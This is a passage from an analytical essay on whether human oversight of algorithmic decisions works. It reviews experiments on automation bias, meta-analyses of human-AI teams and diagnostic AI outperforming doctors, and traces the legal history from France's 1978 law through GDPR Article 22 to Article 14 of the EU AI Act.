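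The treatment group did worse than the model whose advice they were reading. Participants could not tell how accurate the model was, and those who were more confident in their own performance tended to perform worse. To see how far the advice moved people, Green and Chen compared the two groups' average predictions for each defendant:

Influence = (treatment average − control average) / (model's prediction − control average)

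If the control group put a defendant's risk at 30 per cent, the model estimated 50 and the treatment group said 40, the model's influence would be 10/20, or 0.5, because its advice moved people halfway to its estimate. When the model suggested a higher risk than people would otherwise have given, its influence was 25.9 per cent stronger for black defendants than for white ones. Participants were also 36.4 per cent more likely to give a higher risk than the model did when the defendant was black.

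Later in 2019, Green and Chen's *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* added a lending task and tested several ways of presenting the model's advice. Almost every version made people's predictions more accurate than they were without the model. But none of the versions led people to rely on the model more when it was right and less when it was wrong, which is what an overseer has to do.

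The participants in both experiments were laypeople, and judges might do better. In the 2019 pretrial experiment, participants saw only the five facts the model used, plus the defendant's race and sex. They could not question the defendant, hear a lawyer or look up a file, so they had almost no way to discover that the model had made a mistake. The experiment is good evidence against having an untrained person review a score from a summary sheet, but much weaker evidence about an experienced official with independent information.

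### Child-welfare staff who caught errors

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers study officials of that kind. Staff on the county's child-welfare hotline decide whether a call about possible abuse or neglect warrants an investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that combines hundreds of items of administrative data into a risk score from 1 to 20. If the part of the score that predicts a child's removal from the home reached 18, the tool labelled the case a "mandatory screen-in", and the worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

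The county later discovered that the tool had been miscalculating some of its inputs, often by counting a family's past contacts with public services as zero. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores workers saw and what the workers did. Their data covered 11,802 referrals, excluding calls that the law required the county to investigate and calls about families with open investigations.

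Workers paid attention to the tool. They still investigated about 45 per cent of referrals overall, but they chose different ones. Of the cases that a correct calculation would have labelled mandatory, they investigated 58 per cent before the tool was introduced and 71 per cent afterwards.

But the workers did not follow the tool blindly. When it showed a middling score of 11 to 15 that should have been higher, they investigated almost 60 per cent of the cases, compared with about 30 per cent of other cases in the same range. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15 per cent of the other families they visited. The workers had therefore found families whom the investigators also thought needed services, a result that does not depend on treating the tool's corrected score as the truth.

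Workers were less successful at correcting scores that were too high. They were more sceptical of mandatory labels applied by mistake, but still investigated 57 per cent of those cases, compared with 66 per cent of all cases carrying the label. For overestimated scores below the highest range, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no such clear pattern of correction. Human oversight therefore gave less protection to families facing unnecessary investigation than to children whose risk the tool had understated.

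A supervisor's job is also to notice when the system as a whole has gone wrong. Workers in the study compensated for the fault in individual cases but apparently did not recognise that the tool was broken. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that workers might have spotted the fault if the tool had displayed the inputs behind each score, but that the display might also have persuaded them to trust those inputs and stop checking the original records.

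Several conditions may explain why these overseers did so much better than Green and Chen's. The hotline staff heard the call and could open the administrative records, which still held the correct family history. They had time to look, and they had learned the job before the tool existed. They could also disagree with the score, although they needed a supervisor's approval to override the highest scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these conditions probably mattered, but they could not vary them and so could not measure the effect of each. They also ask whether staff hired after the tool arrived would do as well. If Bainbridge was right about skills, the county could lose some of this protection as its experienced workers retire.

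This 2020 study, published a year before the European Commission proposed the AI Act, is the strongest evidence in favour of human oversight among the studies here. It supports the cautious claim that overseers catch errors under the right conditions. Green acknowledges the result but also cites a 2020 study by Kiani and colleagues, in which an algorithm's errors made experts' judgements worse. Other work reviewed by De-Arteaga and colleagues suggests that complex tasks and time pressure can make people rely too heavily on decision aids, while having to answer to others for a decision reduces automation bias.

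### European evidence and the AI Act

More evidence reached European lawmakers while they were negotiating the Act. Walter (2023), in a policy brief published that February, described an online laboratory experiment by Biermann and colleagues in which participants failed to identify and improve incorrect algorithmic recommendations. He concluded that regulators should rely on human overseers only where someone has shown that they prevent harm in the case at hand. The Act's article on human oversight mentions automation bias by name, so Walter was too harsh when he wrote that the Act gave no consideration to human error in supervision.

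An opinion article in The Parliament Magazine similarly argued that human oversight should be tested, not assumed to work. It described an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard an algorithm's bad recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. The article acknowledged that oversight sometimes succeeds, as when child-welfare experts corrected an algorithm's bad advice or people took over from an autonomous car in danger.

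Some of the new evidence was less discouraging. In experiments in the Netherlands, including one with civil servants, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) compared people's willingness to follow a prediction from an algorithm with their willingness to follow the same prediction from a human expert. They did not find general automation bias. This result counts against the idea that officials find machines especially hard to resist, but it doesn't show whether officials are good at spotting bad advice from either source.

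To test whether human overseers stop discrimination, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre recruited about 1,400 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany and asked them to make hiring or lending decisions. Some received recommendations from an AI that discriminated, and others from an AI designed to be fair. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, who ran the study, report that participants followed the advice in 55 per cent of cases whether or not the AI was biased. Human oversight did not prevent discrimination by the biased system. The fair system reduced gender bias in the final decisions but did not remove bias by nationality.

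The Commission has described this result in two different ways. In a summary for policymakers, EU Policy Lab (2024) wrote that overseers "largely ignored AI advice". In a later summary, EU Policy Lab (2025) emphasised that they were just as likely to follow a biased system as a fair one, and concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. The two descriptions are compatible. Someone choosing between two applicants without looking at the advice would still agree with it about half the time, so an agreement rate of 55 per cent suggests that the advice had little influence. The overseers' own biases were probably a bigger problem in this experiment than deference to a biased system.

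Interviews suggest another reason: participants tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. An overseer can have time, training and information and still let a discriminatory recommendation through if it suits the employer. A rule that leaves the employer to choose and instruct the overseer may not prevent this.

The first of these summaries appeared in March 2024, just after the European Parliament voted for the AI Act, so it could hardly have shaped the text, but it can inform how authorities apply the law. Evidence on discrimination is also still limited. Kaya and Bogers (2026), writing about recruitment, note that researchers have seldom compared the fairness of decisions made by people, by AI and by people using AI.

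### Averages across many experiments

Individual experiments differ so much in task and participants that a reader can find support for almost any view. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone, and how well they did together. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, which is the arrangement most human-oversight rules provide for.

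To combine results measured in different units, the researchers used Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of individual scores), with a correction for small samples. A g of 0.5 means that the first group's average was half a standard deviation above the second's. The same researchers' second review, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), was limited to generative AI, meaning systems that produce text or images. *AutoAnalysis* drew on 420 papers and used AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers.

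| | 2024 review | 2026 review |
|---|---|---|
| Type of AI | Mostly older, non-generative systems | Generative systems only |
| Person with AI, compared with person alone | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Person with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

*Hedges' g, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets.*

Both reviews found that people do better with AI than without it, but that the combination does worse on average than whichever of the two is better alone. The reviews share almost no studies, so their agreement is more convincing. The 2026 figure in the bottom row depends on only 171 of the review's 1,955 results, because most experimenters never measured the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues audited their automated method on samples of just 30 papers at each stage, which they treat as a sanity check.

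The relevant comparison depends on the policy. An agency that has always relied on caseworkers and now gives them a score should look at the middle row, where the result is encouraging. A legislator who requires a caseworker to approve an automated system's decisions should look at the bottom row, which shows that adding a person did not, on average, improve on the machine.

The average conceals a split that is more useful than the average itself. In the 2024 review, when people were better at the task than the AI, the combination beat both, with a g of 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination fell short of the AI alone, with a g of −0.54. One set of experiments shows this clearly, because the AI's accuracy, the interface and the pool of participants stayed the same while the task changed:

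| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in images | 73% | 81% | 90% |

If the AI performed equally well with a human partner, people must have corrected at least 17 of its mistakes for every 100 bird images, since it got 27 wrong alone and the pair got only 10 wrong. On the same assumption, people must have changed at least four correct answers to wrong ones for every 100 hotel reviews, because the pair got four fewer right than the AI did alone. If they changed more than four this way, they must also have corrected one mistake for each additional change. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task, unlike those who are bad at it, know when to trust themselves.

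These results do not rule out oversight by a person who is less accurate than the AI. Accuracy scores usually count every error equally, and an overseer who gets four routine cases wrong but prevents one wrongful arrest may be worth having. The experiments also varied so widely that their averages poorly predict what would happen in any particular office. Still, the results put the burden of proof on anyone who assumes that human review can only help.

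The two reviews give less guidance on how to improve oversight. Several official documents in Green's survey recommend explaining the system's output to reviewers. The 2024 review found that explanations made no significant difference. The 2026 review found that people gained more from generative AI when it explained its output, but the studies compared may have differed in other ways. Both reviews suggest dividing the work so that people and AI each do the parts they do best. Only three experiments in the 2024 review had tried this, and their average gain was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. In the larger 2026 review, dividing the work was associated with better results on both comparisons.

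### When the system outperforms its overseer

The split by ability has become more important as AI systems have improved. A study published in *Science* in October 2026, which Microsoft AI presented in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), compared doctors with a diagnostic system called MAI-DxO. Older tests usually gave an AI all the facts at once, often with multiple-choice answers, whereas MAI-DxO has to work up the case as a doctor would. According to The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026), the system uses a simulated panel of experts to decide what to ask the patient, which tests to order and when to revise its working diagnosis.

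On 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Microsoft's AI diagnostic system reached the right diagnosis 83 per cent of the time. Doctors scored 36 per cent with textbooks and online references, and 22 per cent without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80 per cent and doctors 47 per cent. These figures come from EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), which notes that the cases were simulations and that the doctors worked alone, without the specialists they might consult in a hospital. epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) summarises another *Science* study, in which OpenAI's o1, by then an old model, outperformed doctors on tasks that included real emergency cases.

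Suppose one of these doctors oversaw MAI-DxO on the difficult cases and overrode it whenever their diagnoses differed. Accuracy would fall from 83 per cent to the doctor's own 36. If both scores came from the same 100 cases, the system would be wrong in 17. The assumption most favourable to the doctor is that the doctor would be right in all 17. Since the system has 47 more correct diagnoses overall, it would then be right in 64 cases where the doctor was wrong. Even on that assumption, when only one of them was right, it would be the system almost four times as often as the doctor.

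A good overseer would not override so freely. Recognising a sound diagnosis may be easier than finding one, and a doctor who could not solve a case alone might still notice that the system had misread a chart or ordered a dangerous test. Microsoft's published comparison did not include doctors overseeing the system, so it does not show how many errors they would catch. The company plans a hospital study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, but it will compare the system's assessments with doctors' independent ones. The experiment most relevant to an oversight rule would give doctors the system's diagnosis, include some cases where it was wrong, and count both the errors they caught and the correct answers they changed.

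Older research on oversight assumed that an overseer who made enough effort could outperform the machine. This is still true of a caseworker who has spoken to the family, but no longer of a general physician facing a rare disease. The case for having the physician oversee the machine must be that the physician has information the machine lacks, that the physician can catch rare but serious errors, or that oversight serves some purpose other than accuracy.

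### Accountability and dignity

A court can question an official who signed a decision, and a minister can dismiss that official, whether or not the official improved on the system's answer. But some research suggests that people in that position may not feel responsible. Green cites studies in which automation weakened operators' sense of control, responsibility and moral agency. Green and Chen quote earlier work that calls the distance automation creates between people and the consequences of their decisions a "moral buffer".

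Accountability may also improve accuracy, since people who expect to justify a decision show less automation bias. De-Arteaga and colleagues think this finding is important for judges and other officials who are elected or highly visible. An anonymous reviewer clearing a queue of benefit refusals faces much less public scrutiny. A legislature that wanted accountable oversight would have reason to specify who must explain a decision and to whom, as well as requiring a person to make it.

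Dignity is harder to test. Green cites studies in which people considered algorithmic decisions less fair and less trustworthy than human ones. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe a study of families and communities affected by child-welfare algorithms, which found that people's feelings about the tools were shaped by their general distrust of the child-welfare system and by how officials communicated the risk information. An agency employee's approval of a score may therefore do little to reassure a family that distrusts the agency.

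## The limit on solely automated decisions, from France in 1978 to the GDPR and beyond

The oldest human-oversight rule predates nearly all of this research. In January 1978 France enacted a data protection law that restricted decisions made by computer, and the EU's limit on solely automated decisions derives from it. Legislatures on several other continents have since adopted the EU's version or a close variant. The early history is unusually easy to follow because the successive European drafts survive and the European Commission published reasons for them.

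### From a French ban to a European right

The final text of the French law, the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), restricts automated decisions in Article 2. On the plain wording, a court appraising a person's conduct cannot base its decision even partly on automated processing that describes the person's profile or personality. The article is less strict about administrative and private decisions, where it forbids such processing only as the sole basis ("seul fondement"). A bank could therefore use a computer profile as long as it also considered something else. Article 3 gives people a right to know and dispute the information and reasoning behind automated results used against them.

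The French clause on administrative and private decisions reappeared in September 1990, in the European Commission's first proposal for a data protection directive. The proposal let a person object to any "administrative or private decision involving an assessment of his conduct" based solely on automatic processing "defining his profile or personality" (quoted in Bygrave, 2000, *Minding the machine*). It reads almost like a translation of the French clause, with the same elements in the same order. But the Commission left out the stricter rule for courts and turned the French ban into an individual right.

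The wording changed three more times before it reached its present form.

| Text | Decisions covered | Effect on the person | Form of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| French law, 1978 | Appraisals of conduct based on a profile | None required | Ban, stricter for courts |
| Commission proposal, 1990 | Administrative and private appraisals of conduct based on a profile | None required | Individual right |
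| Amended proposal, 1992 | Administrative and private decisions based on a "personality profile" | "adversely affecting him" | Individual right |
| Directive, Article 15, 1995 | Evaluations of "certain personal aspects" | "legal effects", or "significantly affects him" | Individual right, with exceptions for contracts and for decisions authorised by law |
| GDPR, Article 22, 2016 | Any solely automated decision | "legal effects", or "similarly significantly affects" | Right that regulators treat as a ban, with a further exception for explicit consent |

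The phrase "legal or similarly significant effects", which also appears in some American rules, developed in stages. The French law had no such threshold. The 1992 draft required an adverse effect, and the Commission explained that sending a brochure to people selected by computer would not count. The 1995 directive dropped "adversely" and required either legal or significant effects. Article 22 of the GDPR then added "similarly", which seems to mean that a non-legal effect must be about as serious as a legal one.

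In another respect, the rule became broader. Article 15 applied only if the processing evaluated something about the person's character, such as performance at work, creditworthiness or reliability. Bygrave gives the example of a bank that automatically refuses a customer cash. Article 15 did not apply if the bank refused because the account was empty, but it did if the refusal was based on an analysis of the customer's payment history. The GDPR has no such condition and mentions profiling only as one kind of automated processing.

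The GDPR also added human review to the text of the rule. Neither the French law nor Article 15 mentions it. They limit what a computer may do alone, and Article 15's only example of a safeguard is an arrangement that lets people put their point of view. Under Article 22, an organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must offer at least human intervention, a chance to comment and a way to contest the decision. The EU's companion directive on law enforcement, also from 2016, requires human intervention too, but it covers only decisions that have an "adverse" legal effect on a person or affect them significantly.

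National governments implemented Article 15 quite differently. Norway gave people a right they had to exercise, so a lender could refuse applications by computer until somebody objected. Belgium banned the practice outright. *Humans in the GDPR and AIA governance of automated and algorithmic systems* (Lazcoz and de Hert, 2022) reports that the EU's data protection regulators interpret the "right" in Article 22 as a general ban, which applies whether or not anyone invokes it, and that courts in The Hague and Amsterdam have agreed.

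### The drafters' reasons

French lawmakers acted because they feared computers would harm people's liberties, with little evidence that this had happened yet. Early in 1974 the press attacked government plans that included SAFARI, a project to use a single identifier for each person across all public files. The prime minister stopped departments from linking more files without his permission, and the government set up a commission to propose safeguards. The Commission informatique et libertés (1975) looked for cases in which computers had infringed people's liberties and found few. It recommended acting anyway, because computing was spreading quickly and most safeguards would take time to work.

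The commission also sent people to study foreign laws and their first results. It found them full of ideas but too recent to be decisive. Members of parliament also knew about foreign laws. In a debate on 5 October 1977 (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu intégral*, 1977), the deputy Raymond Forni pointed to German controls on private files, and the justice minister replied that every foreign law treated public files differently from private ones. Forni also hoped that the Council of Europe would harmonise national laws, and worried that companies would move their data processing to laxer countries. But the two men were arguing about who should supervise files, not about automated decisions. Bygrave traces the limit on those decisions no further back than the French law, so it was probably France's own idea.

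The European Commission gave two main reasons for taking up this limit. In 1990 it wrote that people have an interest in participating in decisions that matter to them, and lose their influence when an institution judges them only by their "data shadow". In 1992 it added that a computer's output has "an apparently objective and incontrovertible character", so a human decision-maker may give it too much weight and abdicate responsibility.

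That second reason describes automation bias, 24 years before the GDPR. It fits the rule awkwardly, because requiring a person to take part is a weak protection if people tend to defer to computers. The Commission's position makes more sense if a person who just accepts the output has not really made the decision. Its commentary supports this reading. In it, the Commission insists that human judgement "must have its place" and gives the example of an employer who rejects a job applicant purely on the result of a computerised psychological test. Bygrave likewise thinks that a decision is "solely" automated when a person signs it without having any real influence on the outcome. The idea of meaningful human involvement is therefore at least as old as the 1992 draft. But the directive did not specify how much attention the person had to pay, and Article 22 does not either.

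Bygrave finds a concern for human dignity beneath both reasons. He suggests that being judged by a machine could sometimes count as a significant effect in itself, even if the person lost no money.

Jones (2017), in *The right to a human in the loop*, argues that dignity also helps to explain why Europe and the United States diverged. European countries built a right to human involvement to protect the dignity of the person concerned, while American law promoted full automation as a way to make decisions fair and objective. If Jones is right, the technology did not dictate the rule, because governments faced with the same computers saw automation as a danger in Europe and as a remedy for human prejudice in the United States. This weakens any claim that European countries have similar rules simply because they had the same problem.

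Adding a person can also defeat the purpose of a law. Jones (2015), in *The Ironies of Automation Law*, examined five cases, including railway safety, traffic enforcement and the European right. She argued that lawmakers who simply added a person to an automated process, or removed one, tended to leave the value they wanted to protect more exposed than before. She reasoned that people and machines in a system depend on each other, so changing one part disturbs the rest.

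The American legal scholar Aziz Huq doubts that anyone can justify a general right to a human decision. He finds that none of four possible grounds supports one: that human decisions are more accurate across a population, that people have a right to take part and give their reasons, that machines fail to consider each case individually, and that automation harms society more widely, for example by shifting power. He would keep machines away from moral judgements and questions where there is nothing suitable to predict, and otherwise give people a right to "a well-calibrated machine decision". In one of his examples, pressure from residents led Flint, Michigan, to abandon a machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes, and the people who took over the search found far fewer defective pipes.

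Another of Huq's examples counts against his argument, though. An automated background check wrongly flagged an Arkansas woman, Catherine Taylor, who was then refused federal housing assistance until one conscientious person looked into the result. A system can be well calibrated across thousands of applicants and still be wrong about Taylor, who would still need someone to notice the mistake. Her case supports a right to have mistakes corrected, but it does not show that a person should make every decision or that most reviewers would have been as conscientious.

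### Thirty-eight years without a test

Twelve years passed between the French law and the Commission's first proposal, long enough to find out how the French rule was working, but there is no sign that the Commission did so. The reasons Bygrave quotes from its 1990 and 1992 documents concern participation, responsibility and the power of data profiles, and include no results from France.

There may have been few results to find. As late as 2000, Bygrave thought that fully automated decisions of the kind the rule covered were far from widespread. Apart from France, he names only Portugal and Spain as having such a clause before the directive. They legislated in 1991 and 1992, after the Commission had published its proposal, so they could have taken the clause from either the French law or the proposal.

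Article 15 also produced little experience. A person could use it only if there was a decision, it had legal or significant effects, it was based solely on automated processing, and the processing evaluated personal aspects. Bygrave compares this structure to a house of cards because the right did not apply if any one condition was not met. Lazcoz and de Hert write that authorities rarely enforced the article, people understood it poorly, and organisations could easily get around it.

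A proper test would have compared similar decisions with and without human review. For example, a researcher could have sent half of a bank's automated loan refusals to a reviewer, then counted how many the reviewer reversed and how many of those borrowers later repaid. Neither Bygrave nor Lazcoz and de Hert describe such a study of Article 15. Hardly anyone used the right, so researchers would have had few cases to study.

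Regulators and courts have begun to apply Article 22 of the GDPR, which replaced it, but they check whether organisations comply, not whether compliance helps. In 2021 Italy's data protection authority fined the delivery company Foodinho €2.6 million, partly for using algorithms to manage its riders without the required safeguards. In 2020 the district court in The Hague reviewed SyRI, a Dutch government system for detecting benefit and tax fraud. The court declined to decide whether SyRI made automated decisions under the GDPR and instead judged it against the human right to private life.

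### Copies abroad and the pull of adequacy

The EU influences foreign privacy law mainly through adequacy decisions, which allow data transfers to countries with protection equivalent to its own. Many countries have copied EU law. Saliou (2021), in *The European model*, a study for the French data protection authority, cites a finding by the Australian law professor Graham Greenleaf that by 2012, 32 of 39 data protection laws outside Europe were already very similar to the 1995 directive. Some of the pressure was explicit, as when a 2008 trade agreement obliged a group of Caribbean states to set up data protection laws. Elsewhere the influence was friendlier. An association of French-speaking data protection authorities revised Madagascar's draft law before its adoption in 2014, and Tunisia modelled its law on the French one, though it exempted public bodies from some of the obligations.

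None of this shows that adequacy spread the limit on automated decisions in particular, since a country could have wanted adequacy without seeing any need for the limit. In 2000 the EU agreed to let personal data flow to American companies under the Safe Harbor scheme, whose terms did not include it. Bygrave inferred from this that the EU would probably not demand the limit of other countries, and noted that legislators outside Europe had so far shown little wish to adopt it unprompted.

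According to Green's survey, some jurisdictions that adopted a version of the limit prohibit solely automated decisions by default (Argentina, Kenya, Mauritius and South Africa), while others permit them with safeguards (Brazil, Bahrain, Uganda and Québec). A lender in Kenya therefore needs an exception to let a computer alone refuse a loan, but a lender in Brazil may do so, and the applicant is protected by safeguards that apply after the decision.

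Treaty commitments offer slight evidence that the countries most eager for European approval tended to choose the ban, but far too little to establish a motive. Saliou lists eight states outside the Council of Europe that had ratified its data protection convention by 2021, a step that the Commission takes into account when it assesses adequacy. The list includes two of the four countries in the ban group, Argentina and Mauritius, but not Kenya or South Africa. It includes no country from the safeguards group. If ratification had no connection with the choice of rule, the two ratifiers among the eight jurisdictions compared here would still both fall in the ban group about one time in five (4/8 × 3/7 ≈ 0.21).

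Zhang (2025), in *The EU's Digital Footprint*, follows 28 provisions of data protection law in Japan and Singapore from the 1990s to 2022, and scores a point each time a country adopts one that Zhang regards as European. Japan scored 17 points, 12 of them between 2005 and 2016, and Singapore scored nine. Zhang attributes Japan's convergence mainly to socialisation, in which officials absorb another party's norms through long contact. Masao Horibe, for instance, sat on the OECD expert group that drafted the 1980 privacy guidelines, and later helped to write Japan's privacy law and chaired its regulator. Zhang thinks competition mattered more in Singapore. An advisory committee warned in 2002 that neglecting the EU's restrictions on data transfers could put Singapore's businesses at a disadvantage, and Singapore's rival Hong Kong had had a privacy ordinance since 1996.

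The scores make the contrast look sharper than it is, because they count new adoptions and leave out provisions that a country already had. Zhang's own tables show that by 2022 Japan had 22 of the 28 provisions and Singapore had 23. Socialisation is also hard to separate from trade. Zhang's evidence for socialisation includes negotiations over an economic partnership with the EU, and Saliou presents Japan's reforms as a success for the adequacy system. Japanese officials could have both come to share European norms and wanted the data to flow.

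Zhang lists restrictions on automated decisions among the distinctive elements of EU law, but the study's tables for Japan and Singapore have no row for them. Both countries could move much closer to the EU on consent, security and data transfers without changing their rules on automated decisions, so general convergence with EU privacy law is poor evidence about human oversight.

Some scholars think Europe's dominance is overstated. Mercer (2020), in *The Limitations of European Data Protection As A Model for Global Privacy*, points out that American law generally starts from a company's freedom to use data, whereas European law starts from the individual's right to control it. She expected the United States to develop a rival model, which other countries might follow for the sake of the American market. She also doubted that the benefits of GDPR-style rules would justify their cost, which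 for the world's 500 largest companies came to nearly $7 billion before the regulation took effect. Saliou reports a related view from Clarisse Girot, a specialist in Asian privacy law, who expects Europe's pull to weaken as Asian countries trade more with one another. Both arguments are mostly about the future, so they do little to undermine the evidence of past borrowing. But if the trade advantage of following Europe fades and countries still keep their limits on automated decisions, they probably value the limits for their own sake.

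### Applying the five checks

The evidence from wording is clearest in Europe, where the 1990 proposal almost certainly drew on the French clause. Outside Europe, borrowing is very likely because whole privacy laws resemble the EU's, and the comparisons of legal texts described earlier suggest that countries also borrowed from their neighbours. But some laws ban solely automated decisions while others require safeguards, so legislatures did not all copy the clause unchanged.

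The timing is evidence against the idea that countries learned from experience with these rules before adopting them. According to figures that Mercer cites, more than ten countries outside Europe had adopted principles that were new in the GDPR by 2018, and the GDPR took effect only in May of that year. The earliest of the notable penalties she describes came in January 2019. Those countries could not have waited to see how the regulation worked. They could have studied the older directive, but they would have learned little from it about automated decisions except that authorities seldom enforced the rule.

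Contacts between drafters are on record in a few cases. In Madagascar's, they show how European ideas reached the country but not why the government wanted them. The stated reasons are more useful. France feared future abuses, and the Commission wanted people to take part in decisions about themselves and officials to keep responsibility for those decisions. These reasons are serious, and the Commission clearly thought about the clause before borrowing it, but the stated reasons do not include any finding that human involvement had worked.

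The EU strengthened the rule in 2016 by widening its scope and guaranteeing human intervention in some cases, which addressed some of the complaints about Article 15. But the GDPR did not address the research on automation bias, since it kept the word "solely" and set no standard for the competence, time or authority of the person intervening. Britain, which inherited Article 22, has since rewritten it.

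The answer differs by stage. France's rule was an independent response to an expected danger. The EU borrowed the rule but gave its own reasons, so "imitation" is too harsh a word for what the Commission did, though the Commission did not learn from results either. Imitation and the pull of the EU market are both plausible explanations for the rule's spread beyond Europe, and the evidence does not distinguish between them. The dozens of laws that now resemble Article 22 are good evidence that legislators find the principle attractive or useful to adopt, but they add almost nothing to what France knew in 1978 about whether a human reviewer catches a computer's mistakes.

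## Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's second human-oversight rule is Article 14 of the AI Act, adopted in 2024. Whereas Article 22 of the GDPR restricts what a computer may decide about a person, Article 14 lets companies and public bodies use AI for serious decisions as long as somebody can supervise it. It covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk. These include safety components of products such as lifts and medical devices, as well as standalone software that sorts job applicants, scores borrowers or helps an agency decide who receives benefits.

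### What the article requires

Oversight under Article 14 is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially those that remain after a company has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy. The overseer therefore has to deal with whatever the other safeguards missed.

Article 14 divides human oversight between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is running, and the deployer carries out any measures that the provider has identified as the deployer's job. The measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which people use it. For example, a software firm that sells a city a system for scoring benefit claims might build a screen that shows which facts moved each score, and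 write in the instructions that a caseworker should read the file before refusing a claim.

The system must enable its overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

- understand its relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
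- intervene in its operation or halt it safely with a "stop" button or something similar.

Article 14 requires that overseers be able to do these things, not that they do them. The provider has still complied if a caseworker has an override button and never presses it. The article also does not generally require a person to approve each decision. It would allow a benefits office to let the system refuse claims by itself while a supervisor watched and could step in, although the GDPR might forbid this.

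The exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd by comparing it with a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. How much the second person adds depends on how independent the two judgements are. Suppose each checker wrongly confirms 40 per cent of false matches. If they err independently, both will confirm only 16 per cent (0.4 × 0.4), but if the second always agrees with the first, the figure stays at 40 per cent. Even checkers who work separately look at the same two faces, and a resemblance that fools one may well fool the other, so the true figure probably lies in between.

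The two-person check also has a large exemption. EU or national law can waive it as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, fields where a false match can do great harm.

Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. Together, Articles 14 and 26 cover most of what Green found in documents that call for "meaningful" human input. The main gap is information from outside the system. Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County caught errors when they could hear the caller and open the original records, but neither article clearly entitles an overseer to comparable access or the time to use it, unless "support" includes both.

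### From the expert group to the statute

Article 14 grew out of the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which the Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI published in April 2019. The Commission had set up the 52-member group in 2018. The first of the guidelines' seven requirements is human agency and oversight, which can take three forms. A human "in the loop" can intervene in every decision. A human "on the loop" can intervene during design and monitors the system in operation. A human "in command" oversees the system's activity as a whole and decides when to use it. The group thought that intervening in every decision was in many cases neither possible nor desirable. It also treated oversight and testing as partial substitutes, writing that the less oversight people can exercise over a system, the more testing and the stricter governance it needs.

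The Commission's White Paper on AI, published in February 2020, repeated almost word for word the experts' sentence that human oversight "helps ensuring" that AI does not undermine human autonomy, including the grammatical error. Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, list the White Paper's four examples of oversight. A person might have to approve an output before it takes effect, such as the rejection of a social security application, or review it afterwards, such as the refusal of a credit card. Someone might monitor the system and be able to stop it, or the designers might build in limits, such as making a driverless car stop when visibility is poor.

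In April 2021 the Commission proposed the AI Act, and replaced these examples with the list of abilities.

| Element | Guidelines, 2019 | White Paper, 2020 | Proposal, 2021 | Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop button | In the checklist | In the driverless-car example | Required | Required, and the system must halt in a safe state |
| Choosing not to use the system | Part of being "in command" | Not among the examples | Required | Required, in nearly the same words |
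| Over-reliance | A checklist question about work | Not among the examples | Overseers must stay aware of "automation bias" | Almost unchanged |
| Approval before an output takes effect | Possible, but often undesirable | One of the four examples | Only for biometric matches | Only for biometric matches, with exemptions |
| Understanding the system | Not a separate ability | Not among the examples | "Fully understand" its capacities and limitations | "Properly understand" the relevant ones |

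Most of the 2021 draft's wording survived three years of negotiation, and some of it goes back to the expert group. The main omission is the White Paper's example, in which only a person could reject a claim for social security benefits. Weakening "fully understand" to "properly understand" was sensible, because hardly anyone fully understands a large machine-learning model.

The negotiators made the rule more demanding in two places. The 2021 proposal required two people to confirm a biometric match, and the final Act also requires them to do so separately and to have the necessary competence. The proposal mentioned the overseer's competence, training and authority only in a recital, which explains a law but is not binding. The final Act requires deployers to ensure that overseers have all three.

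### The evidence behind the requirement

The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021), which accompanied the proposal, is the best place to check whether the drafters had reason to think oversight works. EU officials write such assessments to set out the problem, compare possible policies and estimate their costs.

The Commission gave several reasons for its five requirements, which include human oversight. It had derived them from the Ethics Guidelines, which more than 350 organisations had piloted. They were largely consistent with international principles, so the EU's framework would be compatible with those of its trade partners. Many careful businesses already met them. Respondents to the consultation on the White Paper also supported them, with 63 per cent calling human oversight "very important" and another 22 per cent calling it important.

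A pilot can show whether companies find a checklist usable, and a consultation can show what people want, but neither shows that overseers catch errors. The Commission cited no experiment or field study of overseers at work when it justified the requirement and predicted its effect on fundamental rights. It expected the requirements to reduce the risks. Relevant research existed by then, including Green and Chen's discouraging experiments and the more favourable study of Allegheny County, so the Commission left out evidence for its case as well as evidence against it.

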